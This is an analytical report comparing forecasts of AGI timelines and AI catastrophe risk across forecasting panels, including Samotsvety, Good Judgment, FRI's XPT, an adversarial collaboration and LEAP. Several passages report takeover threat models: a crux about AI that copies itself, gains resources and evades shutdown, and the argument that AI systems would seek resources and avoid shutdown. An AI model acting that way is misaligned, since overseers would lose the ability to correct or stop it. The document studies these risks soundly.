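The panels disagree more about how soon AGI will come than about whether it will come this century. Their deadlines for the "how soon" question are only months apart, so the only difference in wording that could explain the larger disagreement is how they defined AGI. Samotsvety defined it as a profound transformation, while Good Judgment defined it as the ability to do every human job.

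A survey by FRI gives some idea of how much the choice of panel matters. FRI surveyed participants after its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which superforecasters and specialists forecast threats to humanity. Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that the survey defined AGI in nearly the same words as the FTX Foundation. The 78 superforecasters who answered gave a median of 13% for AGI by 2070. Good Judgment's panel gave 40% for the same year, although its definition sounds harder to meet.

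If the FTX wording made AGI seem much closer, the 13% should have been higher than the 40%. The comparison is imperfect because these were different people, who answered some months earlier without discussion or any reward for accuracy. Still, it doesn't suggest that the looser definition brings superforecasters close to Samotsvety's numbers.

The XPT also had a question similar to the Turing test question that Samotsvety used in 2023. It asked when a single AI system would pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test and three other tests, of knowledge, programming and game-playing. The superforecasters' median was 2060, about 20 years later than Samotsvety's average. The superforecasters had finished forecasting a month before ChatGPT came out, and Samotsvety's panel met almost two months after its release.

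Wording clearly can matter, since a median of 2060 for that system is hard to reconcile with 13% for AGI by 2070. Hadshar found another inconsistency within the survey. About 26% of the superforecasters put AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, but about 38% agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years. So a client can't assume that the definition that looks easier to meet will get the higher forecast.

Samotsvety's question about catastrophe also included misuse. The group gave a 25% chance of an AI takeover and an 81% chance of transformative AI. If a takeover requires transformative AI, these forecasts imply a 31% chance of takeover once such AI exists (0.25 ÷ 0.81). Including misuse may therefore account for about 7 percentage points of the group's 38% forecast for catastrophe.

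Good Judgment's question ended in 2200, and Samotsvety's had no deadline. In the XPT survey, Hadshar reports, superforecasters who assumed AGI by 2070 gave extinction a 1% chance by 2100 and 3% by 2200. The AI specialists gave 6% and 7%. Nobody asked about later centuries, but these figures allow a rough range for the effect of removing the 2200 deadline:

- If the risk rises by a sixth, as the specialists' did, Good Judgment's 6% becomes 7%.
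- If it triples, as the superforecasters' did, the 6% becomes 18%. That is a generous allowance, because a catastrophe from AGI built before 2070 would already have had at least 130 years to happen.

After adjusting for scope and deadline, Samotsvety's 31% compares with 7% to 18%. Those two differences would then explain between a quarter and three-fifths of the original 32-point gap. The FTX rule, which counts any AI that ruins humanity's future as AGI, might explain a little more. The rest probably comes from differences in who was on the panels.

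### Ties to effective altruism

Samotsvety recruited mostly from the top of public forecasting platforms, but also added some strong forecasters through social connections. Lifland says this tilted the group towards effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and whose members often consider AI a leading danger. To check for bias, he calculated separate results for the five forecasters who had not been highly engaged in the movement before joining Samotsvety.

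The five are among the eleven, so comparing them with the whole group understates how much they differ from the other six. The last column below gives a rough estimate of the other six's answers, ignoring those that Lifland dropped.

| Question | All eleven | The five | The other six, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by 2100 | 25% | 14% | 38% |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | 81% | 86% | 76% |
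| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 38% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 69% |
| Catastrophe, given AGI by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 53% |

The five were slightly more confident than the others that advanced AI would come this century, but much less worried about what it would do. Any influence the movement had on the panel doesn't seem to be a general enthusiasm for AI.

With so few people, the difference could also be due to chance. Judging by the range of answers on takeover, a random split of eleven such forecasters into groups of five and six would produce a gap this large about one time in four. If Lifland also dropped the highest and lowest answers among the five, the 14% comes from three people.

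The five aren't an ideal comparison group either, because they had joined a team where most people took AI risk seriously, and several became more involved in effective altruism afterwards. But they put the chance of catastrophe at 23%, nearly four times Good Judgment's 6%, so earlier ties to the movement can't fully explain the gap.

### Who chose to take part

Samotsvety noted in 2023 that forecasters who find AI important may have been more likely to volunteer, and that nearly the same people had taken part in 2022. Self-selection therefore can't explain much of the rise between the two rounds, but it could have raised the forecasts in both.

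Who takes part could considerably change Samotsvety's average forecast. Eight of the sixteen people on its member list gave forecasts in January 2023, and their average probability of AGI by 2030 was 30.5%. If the other eight had stayed away because they thought AGI was far off, and would each have said 10%, the average for all sixteen would have been about 20%. A one-line forecast from each absent member would have shown how much their absence affected the average.

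Good Judgment's panel may also have selection effects, since superforecasters could choose whether to join a project about AI. Skeptics could be overrepresented or underrepresented, because people who think AI risk is exaggerated may be keen to say so in a paid review, or may find the subject too silly to spend weeks on.

### Were they better informed?

Lifland thinks Samotsvety's forecasts deserve more weight than those of superforecasters in general. His ranking of sources on existential risk from AI runs from most to least trusted:

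1. individuals with great judgment who have spent a very long time on the question, such as Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra, who built a well-known model of AI timelines
2. Samotsvety's combined forecasts
3. superforecasters' combined forecasts
4. AI specialists with great judgment who have spent less time on it
5. everything else, including Metaculus and surveys of AI researchers.

He is least sure about the fourth group, which he could see ranking anywhere from second to fourth. He objects that Metaculus rewards shallow forecasts on many questions. He guesses that fewer than a fifth of its AI forecasters have done anything equivalent to reading Carlsmith's report. He thinks most AI researchers have incoherent views on the subject because they don't see forecasting very powerful AI as their job.

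Lifland admits he is biased about the second and third places in his ranking, and he founded the group he ranks second. His ranking also gives a client a reason to lower Samotsvety's estimate of a 25% chance of AI takeover. Carlsmith, whom he ranks above the group, had already put the chance of a power-seeking catastrophe by 2070 at more than 10%. Even allowing for the different deadlines, that doesn't obviously support Samotsvety's 25%.

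Time spent on a question is also a flawed measure of how much to trust a forecaster. Forecasters learn by studying a danger, but people rarely spend years on one they consider negligible. Ranking forecasters by time spent will therefore favour high estimates, even if studying the danger changes nobody's mind.

Epoch AI rated Samotsvety's forecast highest of five judgment-based forecasts. Eight staff members each weighted the forecasts by how likely they thought each source was to be well calibrated on this problem.

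| Forecast | Average weight | Median year for AGI or transformative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | 0.40 | 2043 |
| Metaculus | 0.23 | 2039 |
| Ajeya Cotra | 0.17 | 2040 |
| Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI timelines | 0.12 | 2060 |
| AI Impacts survey of 738 machine learning researchers | 0.08 | 2059 |

Five of the eight staff members put Samotsvety first, two preferred Cotra and one preferred Metaculus. The weights they gave Samotsvety ranged from 0.24 to 0.55. The rating measures the staff's confidence, since none of the forecasts could yet be scored. Epoch says most of the staff already knew and trusted Samotsvety's and Metaculus's forecasting. Epoch had also asked for Samotsvety's update, and it thanks Misha Yagudin, one of the group's founders, for comments on the review. Good Judgment's panel wasn't among the five choices.

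The weight made little difference to Epoch's combined forecast. With Samotsvety, the five sources give a 57% chance by 2050, and without it the other four give about 55%.

Epoch also changed Samotsvety's numbers slightly when it fitted a smooth curve to each person's forecasts. The combined chance of AGI by 2100 rose from 81% to 89%, probably because such a curve always reaches 100% eventually, even though two of the eight forecasters had said that AGI might never arrive. Samotsvety's own figures are therefore better to quote as the group's forecast.

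About five of Samotsvety's eleven forecasters in 2022 had some AI expertise. A similar share of Good Judgment's first-round reviewers, ten of 21, called themselves AI experts, and they had read Carlsmith's report too. If Samotsvety was better informed, the advantage must have come from something harder to see, such as the quality of the expertise or the hours spent with AI systems. 80,000 Hours credits the group with engaging much more deeply with AI than the XPT's superforecasters, but lists as a weakness that its members were selected for thinking AI is "a big deal".

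### Were they less independent?

Friends who study the same report together and work in overlapping organisations may share mistakes as well as knowledge. The 2022 answers varied too widely to be explained by simple conformity, but a group's average forecast can be too high even when its members disagree widely.

Some members have professional ties to the subject. Tolga Bilge took part in the 2022 and 2024 forecasts, and the newsletter directory Reletter lists him as a policy researcher at the campaign group ControlAI. As with Newport's former role there, this is no reason to dismiss his forecasts, but a client should know about it before treating the panel as an outside check on the worries of people in AI safety.

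Vidur Kapur's profile on the same page lists Good Judgment, Samotsvety, the Swift Centre, Sentinel and RAND. Such overlap should bring the teams' forecasts closer together, which makes the gap between Samotsvety's and Good Judgment's more striking.

### Recruiting to tell knowledge from selection

More forecasts from the existing panels won't show which account is right, because the people who know most about AI are often the ones who chose to study it. A client has to separate knowledge of AI from the choice to study it when recruiting a panel.

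The client can invite forecasters based only on their track records, without naming the subject, and pay enough that nearly everyone accepts. Before revealing the topic, the client collects quick forecasts on various questions, including some about AGI and catastrophe. Each person also takes a short test of AI knowledge and lists any relevant jobs, funding and community ties. The client then splits these forecasters at random into two groups. One spends several weeks studying AI, using current systems and reading the best arguments on both sides, while the other studies an unrelated subject for the same length of time. A third group is made up of people who volunteered for an AI panel.

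These invented results for the chance of catastrophe show how the two explanations would differ.

| Group | Before study | After, if knowledge explains the gap | After, if selection explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafted, studied AI | 6% | 28% | 7% |
| Drafted, studied something else | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Volunteers, studied AI | 30% | 32% | 31% |

If the drafted forecasters move most of the way to the volunteers' forecasts after studying AI, Samotsvety's higher numbers probably reflect what its members learned. If they hardly move, the volunteers were probably already worried about AI when they joined. A result in between would let the client estimate how much learning and prior worry each contribute.

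Opinions vary so much that each group would need more than a few people. If answers were as spread out as Samotsvety's, the client would need about 16 people in each drafted group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as that between 6% and 38%. Detecting a difference half as large in log odds would take about 60 people per group. Comparing each person's forecasts before and after study would reduce the number needed, because much of the variation comes from people's initial forecasts.

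If forecasters raise their estimates after studying material about AI, this would show that the material persuades good forecasters, but not that it is correct. The client can get some evidence of whether it is correct by adding AI questions that resolve within a year and checking whether the forecasters who studied AI do better on them.

Another option is to recruit people because they disagree. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute chose 11 people sceptical of AI catastrophe and 11 concerned about it. This makes each side's starting view explicit and is a good way to find out why they disagree. But the client shouldn't average the 22 answers, because the result would depend on the decision to recruit equal numbers from each side.

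A client who can only afford an existing team can still ask the team how many members it invited, who declined, and what the absent members would have forecast. The team can also report results separately for members with and without earlier ties to the subject, as Lifland did, and state how many people contributed to each figure.

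## Where superforecasters and AI specialists differ, and why

Samotsvety and Good Judgment are hard to compare because they answered different questions. FRI avoided this problem by asking superforecasters and AI specialists the same questions. In its 2022 tournament, the XPT, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI specialist gave 3%. The groups also disagreed about when advanced AI would arrive. By 2026 they agreed on timing, but FRI's studies give several reasons to think they still disagree about the danger.

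### The tournament of 2022

Between June and October 2022, 169 people forecast threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They were 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). Hadshar reverses these numbers, which can't be right, because 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions. Only about 30 of the specialists worked on AI. The rest included graduate students with backgrounds in synthetic biology (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*).

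The tournament had four stages, in which participants worked in teams to refine their forecasts and written explanations. FRI gave prizes for good explanations, so participants had an incentive to make arguments that helped others. Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2100, so FRI used "reciprocal scoring" for forecasts about years after 2030. Each person gave their own forecast and predicted what the other superforecasters and specialists would say, and they scored higher the closer those predictions were to the actual answers from each group.

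These are the medians for AI. A catastrophe means that more than 10% of people die within five years, and extinction means a population below 5,000.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI specialists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
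| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

The ratio shrinks as the deadline moves further away, so the groups differ most about the near future. They seem to disagree mostly about whether a catastrophe will happen, and much less about how bad it would be. For 2100, dividing each group's median probability of extinction by its median probability of catastrophe suggests that superforecasters thought about 18% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, and specialists about 25%. These figures are rough, because the ratio of two medians can differ from the typical forecaster's ratio.

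Specialists also gave higher estimates than superforecasters for the other extinction risks, though the gap was much wider for AI. Some of the disagreement about AI may therefore come from a general difference in how the two groups estimate the probability of rare disasters.

Within both groups, people with higher reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. The five AI specialists in the top fifth gave a median estimate of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, less than a tenth of the figure for all AI specialists. But a high score may show that someone knows how superforecasters think rather than what AI will do. The superforecasters' advantage in reciprocal scoring came from predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting specialists. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts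 with each other.

The gap had little effect on the groups' advice on spending. When FRI asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 extra researchers, among the threats, both groups gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters did so even though they thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was almost twice as likely as an AI one. They put nuclear war first only when they had to divide $50 billion in a world spending nothing on any of the threats, and only in the survey after the tournament.

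### How much of the gap was about timing

Superforecasters expected advanced AI later than specialists did. For the system that had to pass a Turing test and three other tests, the specialists' median year was 2046 and the superforecasters' was 2060. The order was the same on other questions.

| Question | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by 2050 that AGI exists | 20.5% | 46% |
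| The same, by 2100 | 74.8% | 87% |
| AGI by 2070, on nearly the FTX definition | 13% | 20% |
| World economy grows more than 15% in one year, by 2070 | 3.8% | 15% |

Only nine specialists gave a date for the advanced system and only five answered the Bostrom question, and answers from so few people can be unreliable. Hadshar reports one question from both the tournament and the survey afterwards, on whether the economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100. The specialists' median was 25% in the tournament, where five answered, and 5% in the survey, where 23 did. The superforecasters' median hardly changed, from 2.75% to 3%.

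The survey can be used to test whether specialists were more worried only because they expected AGI sooner. If they were, the two groups should agree once both assume the same date. Among respondents, superforecasters had given extinction by 2100 a 0.225% chance in the tournament, and specialists had given it 2%.

| Chance of extinction | Superforecasters | AI specialists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
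| By 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

When forecasters assumed AGI by 2070, the superforecasters' risk estimate more than quadrupled and the specialists' tripled. The specialists' estimate fell from nine times the superforecasters' to six times, so most of the gap was not due to disagreement about when AGI arrives. Extending the forecast by another century narrowed the gap more. Superforecasters seem to have expected the dangers of AGI to take much longer to play out than specialists did.

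In percentage points, though, the gap between the groups grew, from about 1.8 with no assumption about AGI to 5 with AGI by 2070. The difference in points is the relevant measure for a client estimating expected deaths. The survey didn't define extinction, so small differences between these numbers mean little.

### Why FRI tried again

Neither group persuaded the other much during the tournament, despite months of teamwork and prizes for persuasive reasoning. Rosenberg and colleagues collect several explanations from critics. Scott Alexander thought many participants had hardly met the arguments that AI could cause human extinction before, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them alongside a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Another participant, Damien Laird, said people commented less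 as the tournament went on.

All three criticisms suggest that a longer and better-informed debate might have brought the groups closer to agreement. In April and May 2023, FRI tested this with an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds.

FRI recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had given AI extinction less than a 1% chance in the XPT and had explained their reasoning well. It also recruited 11 people it expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of these "concerned" participants. All 11 were specialists, but several also had strong public forecasting records, and two of the sceptics were specialists. FRI chose the two groups because they disagreed, so the gap between them does not measure the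 gap between superforecasters and specialists in general.

The sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century may be the most important in history, and most attended question sessions with AI risk experts from organisations including Google DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had an hour-long video call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarize the other's view. FRI's staff moderated about 35 of these calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

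After eight weeks, the sceptics' median had risen from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public responded to AI that spring, just after GPT-4 came out. The news therefore contributed to the small convergence, as did the debate.

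The study's narrow definition of existential catastrophe covered only extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below a million, or the economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Like FRI's definition of extinction, it left out an AI takeover that most people survive. But that doesn't explain the disagreement. When FRI asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of people within five years, the concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%.

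### What would change their minds by 2030

Participants and staff suggested about 250 "cruxes", events before 2030 that would change people's estimates of the risk. FRI turned the best into 33 questions that took participants about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour. Participants gave the same kinds of conditional forecast as in McCaslin and colleagues' study, but about existential catastrophe rather than extinction.

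These are the medians for five of the questions. METR, then called ARC Evals, is an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
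| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimate of the risk | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median XPT superforecaster gives AI extinction at least 5% | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

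Each group would learn most from people like themselves changing their minds. If the alignment researchers became much less worried, the median sceptic wouldn't change their estimate at all. One sceptic explained that those researchers think so differently that a change in their views wouldn't mean much. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is because participants expect someone whose reasoning they trust to change their mind only because of good evidence. The views of the people either group admires are therefore a poor way to settle the argument.

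Faster economic growth comes up often in debates about AI, but it would not change the median person's estimate of the risk in either group. More than half the participants in each group thought it had little to do with existential catastrophe. A client can still use growth forecasts for economic planning, but shouldn't expect them to give early warning of extinction.

The METR question reduced disagreement between the groups more than any other. It was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, but for the median pair it removed only about 5% of the disagreement.

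That pair had the aliases Yael and Blake. Yael, who was concerned, put the chance of existential catastrophe at 22.9%, and Blake, a sceptic, put it at 0.2%. Yael thought METR had a 31.5% chance of finding the dangerous abilities. The finding would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 30.5%, and its absence would lower it to 19.4%. Blake's estimate would stay at about 0.2% either way. The gap between them would therefore grow from 22.7 points to about 30.3 after a positive finding, or shrink to about 19.2 without one.

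To average these, FRI combined Yael's 31.5% with Blake's 15% for the finding itself, using the geometric mean of odds, and got 22%. The expected gap is then 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points, roughly one point less than before. (FRI's own measure comes from information theory and gives a reduction of 5.35%, or 1.2 points.)

Using Yael's own 31.5% instead of the 22% gives an expected gap of 22.7 points, the same as at the start. This is because a consistent forecaster's current estimate equals the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. If Yael and Blake agreed on how likely the finding was, and Yael remained the more worried of the two whatever METR found, neither could expect the result to bring them closer on average. All the expected convergence therefore comes from their disagreement about what METR will find.

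A similar limit applies to the sceptics alone. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. A low estimate therefore implies that a big change of mind is unlikely, however open-minded the person is. Most of the questions' small effects follow from this limit and don't show that the participants were stubborn.

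Learning the answers to some questions would push people further apart. The two groups gave median probabilities of 43% and 2% that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2070, and their answers didn't overlap. People also disagreed, even within each group, about what such growth would mean. If it happened, ten of the 22 would become more worried about existential catastrophe, eight would become less worried, and four wouldn't change. Some thought it would show that people can control very powerful AI, and others thought it would show that dangerous AI was on its way.

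The conditional forecasts are shaky. One question asked about two AI disasters with a rising death toll. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk if they happened was 37% after ten minutes' thought and 17% after an hour, so the disasters went from raising the group's estimate to lowering it. Individual answers after an hour included 6% and 90%. FRI also didn't ask for forecasts of the risk if several of the events happened together, so nobody can add up the questions' effects to work out how much of the gap would remain in 2030.

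### History and the burden of proof

By the end, each side could describe most of the other's arguments. The sceptics thought that extinction would take many separate failures, that killing everyone is extremely hard, and that society would respond to early signs of danger. The concerned participants thought that alignment is difficult, that competition makes developers careless, and that AI systems with many different goals would all have reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown.

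These arguments rest on different readings of history. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that people have often predicted upheavals from technologies that turned out to matter much less. The concerned group started from what happened to other species when humans arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents. Both patterns are real, but data on them cannot show whether AI belongs with past technologies or with more capable species. A forecaster will start with a very low base rate for extinction if they treat AI as a new technology, and a high one if they treat it as a more capable species.

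The choice also determines which side has to prove its case. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but one thought it extraordinary to claim that AI would kill everyone, and the other thought it extraordinary to claim that people would survive indefinitely alongside something much smarter. A concerned participant called the two styles of reasoning "default-success", in which people survive unless a series of things goes wrong, and "default-failure", in which they die unless a series of things goes right. As in the debate over Carlsmith's six premises, the estimate can come out low or high depending on which series of events a forecaster lists.

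The sceptics' summaries of the other side fell short in only one place. The first argument on the concerned group's list was that survival would require many things to go right. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) summary pointed out that this argument is missing from the sceptics' list of the best arguments for concern. FRI had asked for only three arguments, so the sceptics may have understood this one and ranked it lower. Still, the omission weakens the claim that the two sides fully understood each other, because the burden of proof depends on this argument.

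Other commenters disagreed about what the failure to persuade shows. One suggested that people concerned about AI have to rely on long theoretical arguments because nobody has built a superintelligent AI. Anyone who predicts a break with the past must explain why it would happen, this commenter argued, while a sceptic can point to the record. Another replied that this doesn't make long arguments any more reliable, and that failing to persuade people with a good forecasting record is a strong sign that an argument isn't good enough, especially when those making it would be among the most important people in history if they were right.

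That reply has some force, since the sceptics had less at stake and put in more hours. But it depends on good forecasters being able to recognise a sound argument of this kind. They built their records on questions where base rates work well, and a habit of discounting theory that may have helped them there could mislead them on this question.

In the XPT, superforecasters forecast computing costs, spending and other inputs to Ajeya Cotra's model, which estimates when developers will be able to afford enough computing power to train transformative AI. With those inputs, the model gives a roughly 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When asked directly, superforecasters gave 3.8%. The direct question defined transformative AI as economic growth above 15%, which explains some of the difference. The rest suggests that they didn't trust the model even with their own inputs.

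### What the sceptics expect after 2100

The two groups agreed that AI would probably outperform human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned.

FRI asked both groups when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

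The sceptics gave several reasons for this long delay. Even once AI can do 95% of mental work, the rest may be hard to automate, as it has been with self-driving cars. AI may take much longer to gain physical skills than mental ones, and it would need physical skills to gain control of resources. The sceptics also gave a 20% chance that people would build powerful AI but not use it widely, compared with 4% among the concerned.

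A participant suggested asking about a wider range of harms over a longer period. FRI counted extinction caused by AI, a 50% fall in the human population, and a drop in average well-being below 4 out of 10.

| When one of these harms first happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

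(The sceptics' column adds up to more than 100% because each figure is a separate median.)

The two groups give similar estimates of the total risk over the next thousand years, with the concerned group at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. The concerned group expects nearly all of the danger this century, while the sceptics spread it over the whole period. The difference in timing is more informative than the agreement on the total, because nobody has a track record of forecasting a thousand years ahead and many participants said their long-range numbers were very uncertain.

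The top row is more useful to a client. The sceptics put the chance of serious harm before 2100 at 7.6%, about 60 times their 0.12% estimate for existential catastrophe over the same period. The concerned group's estimate for serious harm is less than five times the sceptics', compared with more than 160 times for existential catastrophe. For a government that would regard the loss of half its population as a disaster, whether or not humanity eventually recovered, 0.12% understates the danger the sceptics see. Several sceptics objected to having that figure read as their estimate of the danger, including one who wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

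### Timelines in 2026

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *Introducing LEAP* describes the panel as a three-year survey of specialists, superforecasters and the public. The specialists include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists.

The eighth survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system also had to cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median specialist and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. Assuming they would, the specialists' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters'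 was 2047, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| | XPT, 2022 | LEAP, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What has to exist | A system that passes a Turing test and three other tests | AGI, on LEAP's definition |
| Assumption | None | It happens before 2100 |
| Superforecasters' median year | 2060 | 2047 |
| Specialists' median year | 2046 | 2050 |

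Superforecasters went from expecting AGI 14 years later than specialists did to expecting it three years earlier. The groups' agreement matters more than the reversal, because a three-year gap is small compared with the specialists' own uncertainty. The specialists gave a 25% chance that AGI would arrive by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, again assuming it comes before 2100. They also disagree a great deal with each other. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025), the first LEAP report, found that disagreement between specialists accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each person's own uncertainty for the other half.

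Assuming that AGI arrives this century makes the 2026 dates look earlier. With an 80% chance of AGI this century, the overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. For specialists, that happens in about 2057, halfway between 2050 and 2065. If the superforecasters' dates are similarly spread out, their equivalent is about 2054. The superforecasters' dates would then have moved about six years earlier since the XPT, and the specialists' about 11 years later.

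LEAP's specialists probably gave a later date because they were forecasting something harder. Four years of rapid progress would be unlikely to make specialists expect the same system later. A system could pass a two-hour conversation test without being able to outperform a top lawyer, accountant and engineer at nearly everything they do at a desk. The XPT date also came from a different group, nine AI specialists, while LEAP's panel includes economists and policy researchers, who may expect slower change. FRI's summary doesn't separate these effects.

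New evidence is a better explanation for superforecasters' move to earlier dates, which a harder definition can't explain. LEAP provides some support for this. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, its panellists forecast how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is the technology of a decade (e.g. credit cards) and 8 is the technology of a century (e.g. electricity). Among those who took both surveys, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the specialists' from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters moved about twice as far and closed roughly half the gap in nine months. Because the same people answered the same question both times, changes in the panel or the wording can't explain the shift.

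Superforecasters now also expect some nearer milestones sooner than specialists do. They gave 2028 as the median year when AI would succeed at least 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, and specialists gave 2030.

In LEAP's AGI question, forecasters predict when most of the panel will agree that AGI has arrived, so a forecaster who expects AGI in 2045 but thinks the other panellists will be slow to admit it should give a later date. FRI has revised its report of another LEAP question after readers noticed an error over this kind of framing. A client who uses the dates should describe them as forecasts of when the panel will agree.

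### Whether the gap on risk has closed

The Forecasting Research Institute reports no forecast of extinction or catastrophe from the 2026 survey, so agreement on AGI could be mistaken for agreement on its dangers. The earlier studies suggest that forecasters can agree about AGI without agreeing about its dangers. In the adversarial collaboration, the two sides gave nearly the same chance of powerful AI by 2100, but their estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 160.

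LEAP's specialists gave about a 60% chance of AGI by 2065 (80% × 75%). To estimate roughly how much the new timelines alone might change, suppose both groups now give 60% for 2070. Suppose also that, as in the XPT survey, superforecasters give a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070, and specialists give 6%. The overall chance of AGI by 2070 followed by extinction by 2100 would then be 0.6% for superforecasters and 3.6% for specialists. The superforecasters' estimate would be well above the 0.225% they gave in 2022, but the specialists' would still be six times theirs.

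Superforecasters may also have changed their minds about what happens after AGI. By 2024, the small group in McCaslin and colleagues' study had raised its average probability of extinction, though mostly because of one person. But 70% of LEAP's superforecasters expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of its specialists. Someone can expect a positive effect and still see a small chance of disaster, so this is weak evidence about extinction. To find out whether the gap remains, a client would have to ask both groups the XPT's extinction question again, with and without assuming AGI by 2070.

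## How the forecasts have fared on AI questions already settled

Questions about test scores, a mathematics competition, company revenue and a laboratory trial have settled since 2021, though forecasts about AI in 2070 can't be scored yet. Forecasters mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests, and superforecasters underestimated it by more than specialists did. Both groups overestimated how much AI would help beginners with laboratory work in the trial, but superforecasters came closest.

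### Four benchmarks in 2021

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that developers use to compare AI systems. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, paid forecasters on Hypermind to predict the best score any system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
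| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, from high school to professional level | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising what happens in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial version | Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. On MATH, the forecasters had expected AI to score about 52% in 2025, but it reached that score almost three years early. They overestimated progress on only one benchmark, which measures how well systems withstand deliberate interference.

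Minerva, the language model that scored 50.3% on MATH, came out on the day of the deadline. Had the deadline been a day earlier, the best score would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high instead of too low. A client can make the result less sensitive to one release by also asking when AI will reach a certain score.

Low pay and a restrictive entry form may have contributed to the errors. Prizes averaged about $20 per forecaster per question, and Hypermind's form sometimes prevented people from entering a range as wide as they wanted. But Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score, with no such limit on the range. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance that the score would exceed 50.3%, which AI had already reached by mid-2022.

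The forecasters had very little data to extrapolate from, because developers had tried only a few systems on MATH. Other benchmarks could have supplied a base rate. For example, the best score on LAMBADA, an earlier language test, rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's publication. One example is a small reference class, but it would have justified a much wider range.

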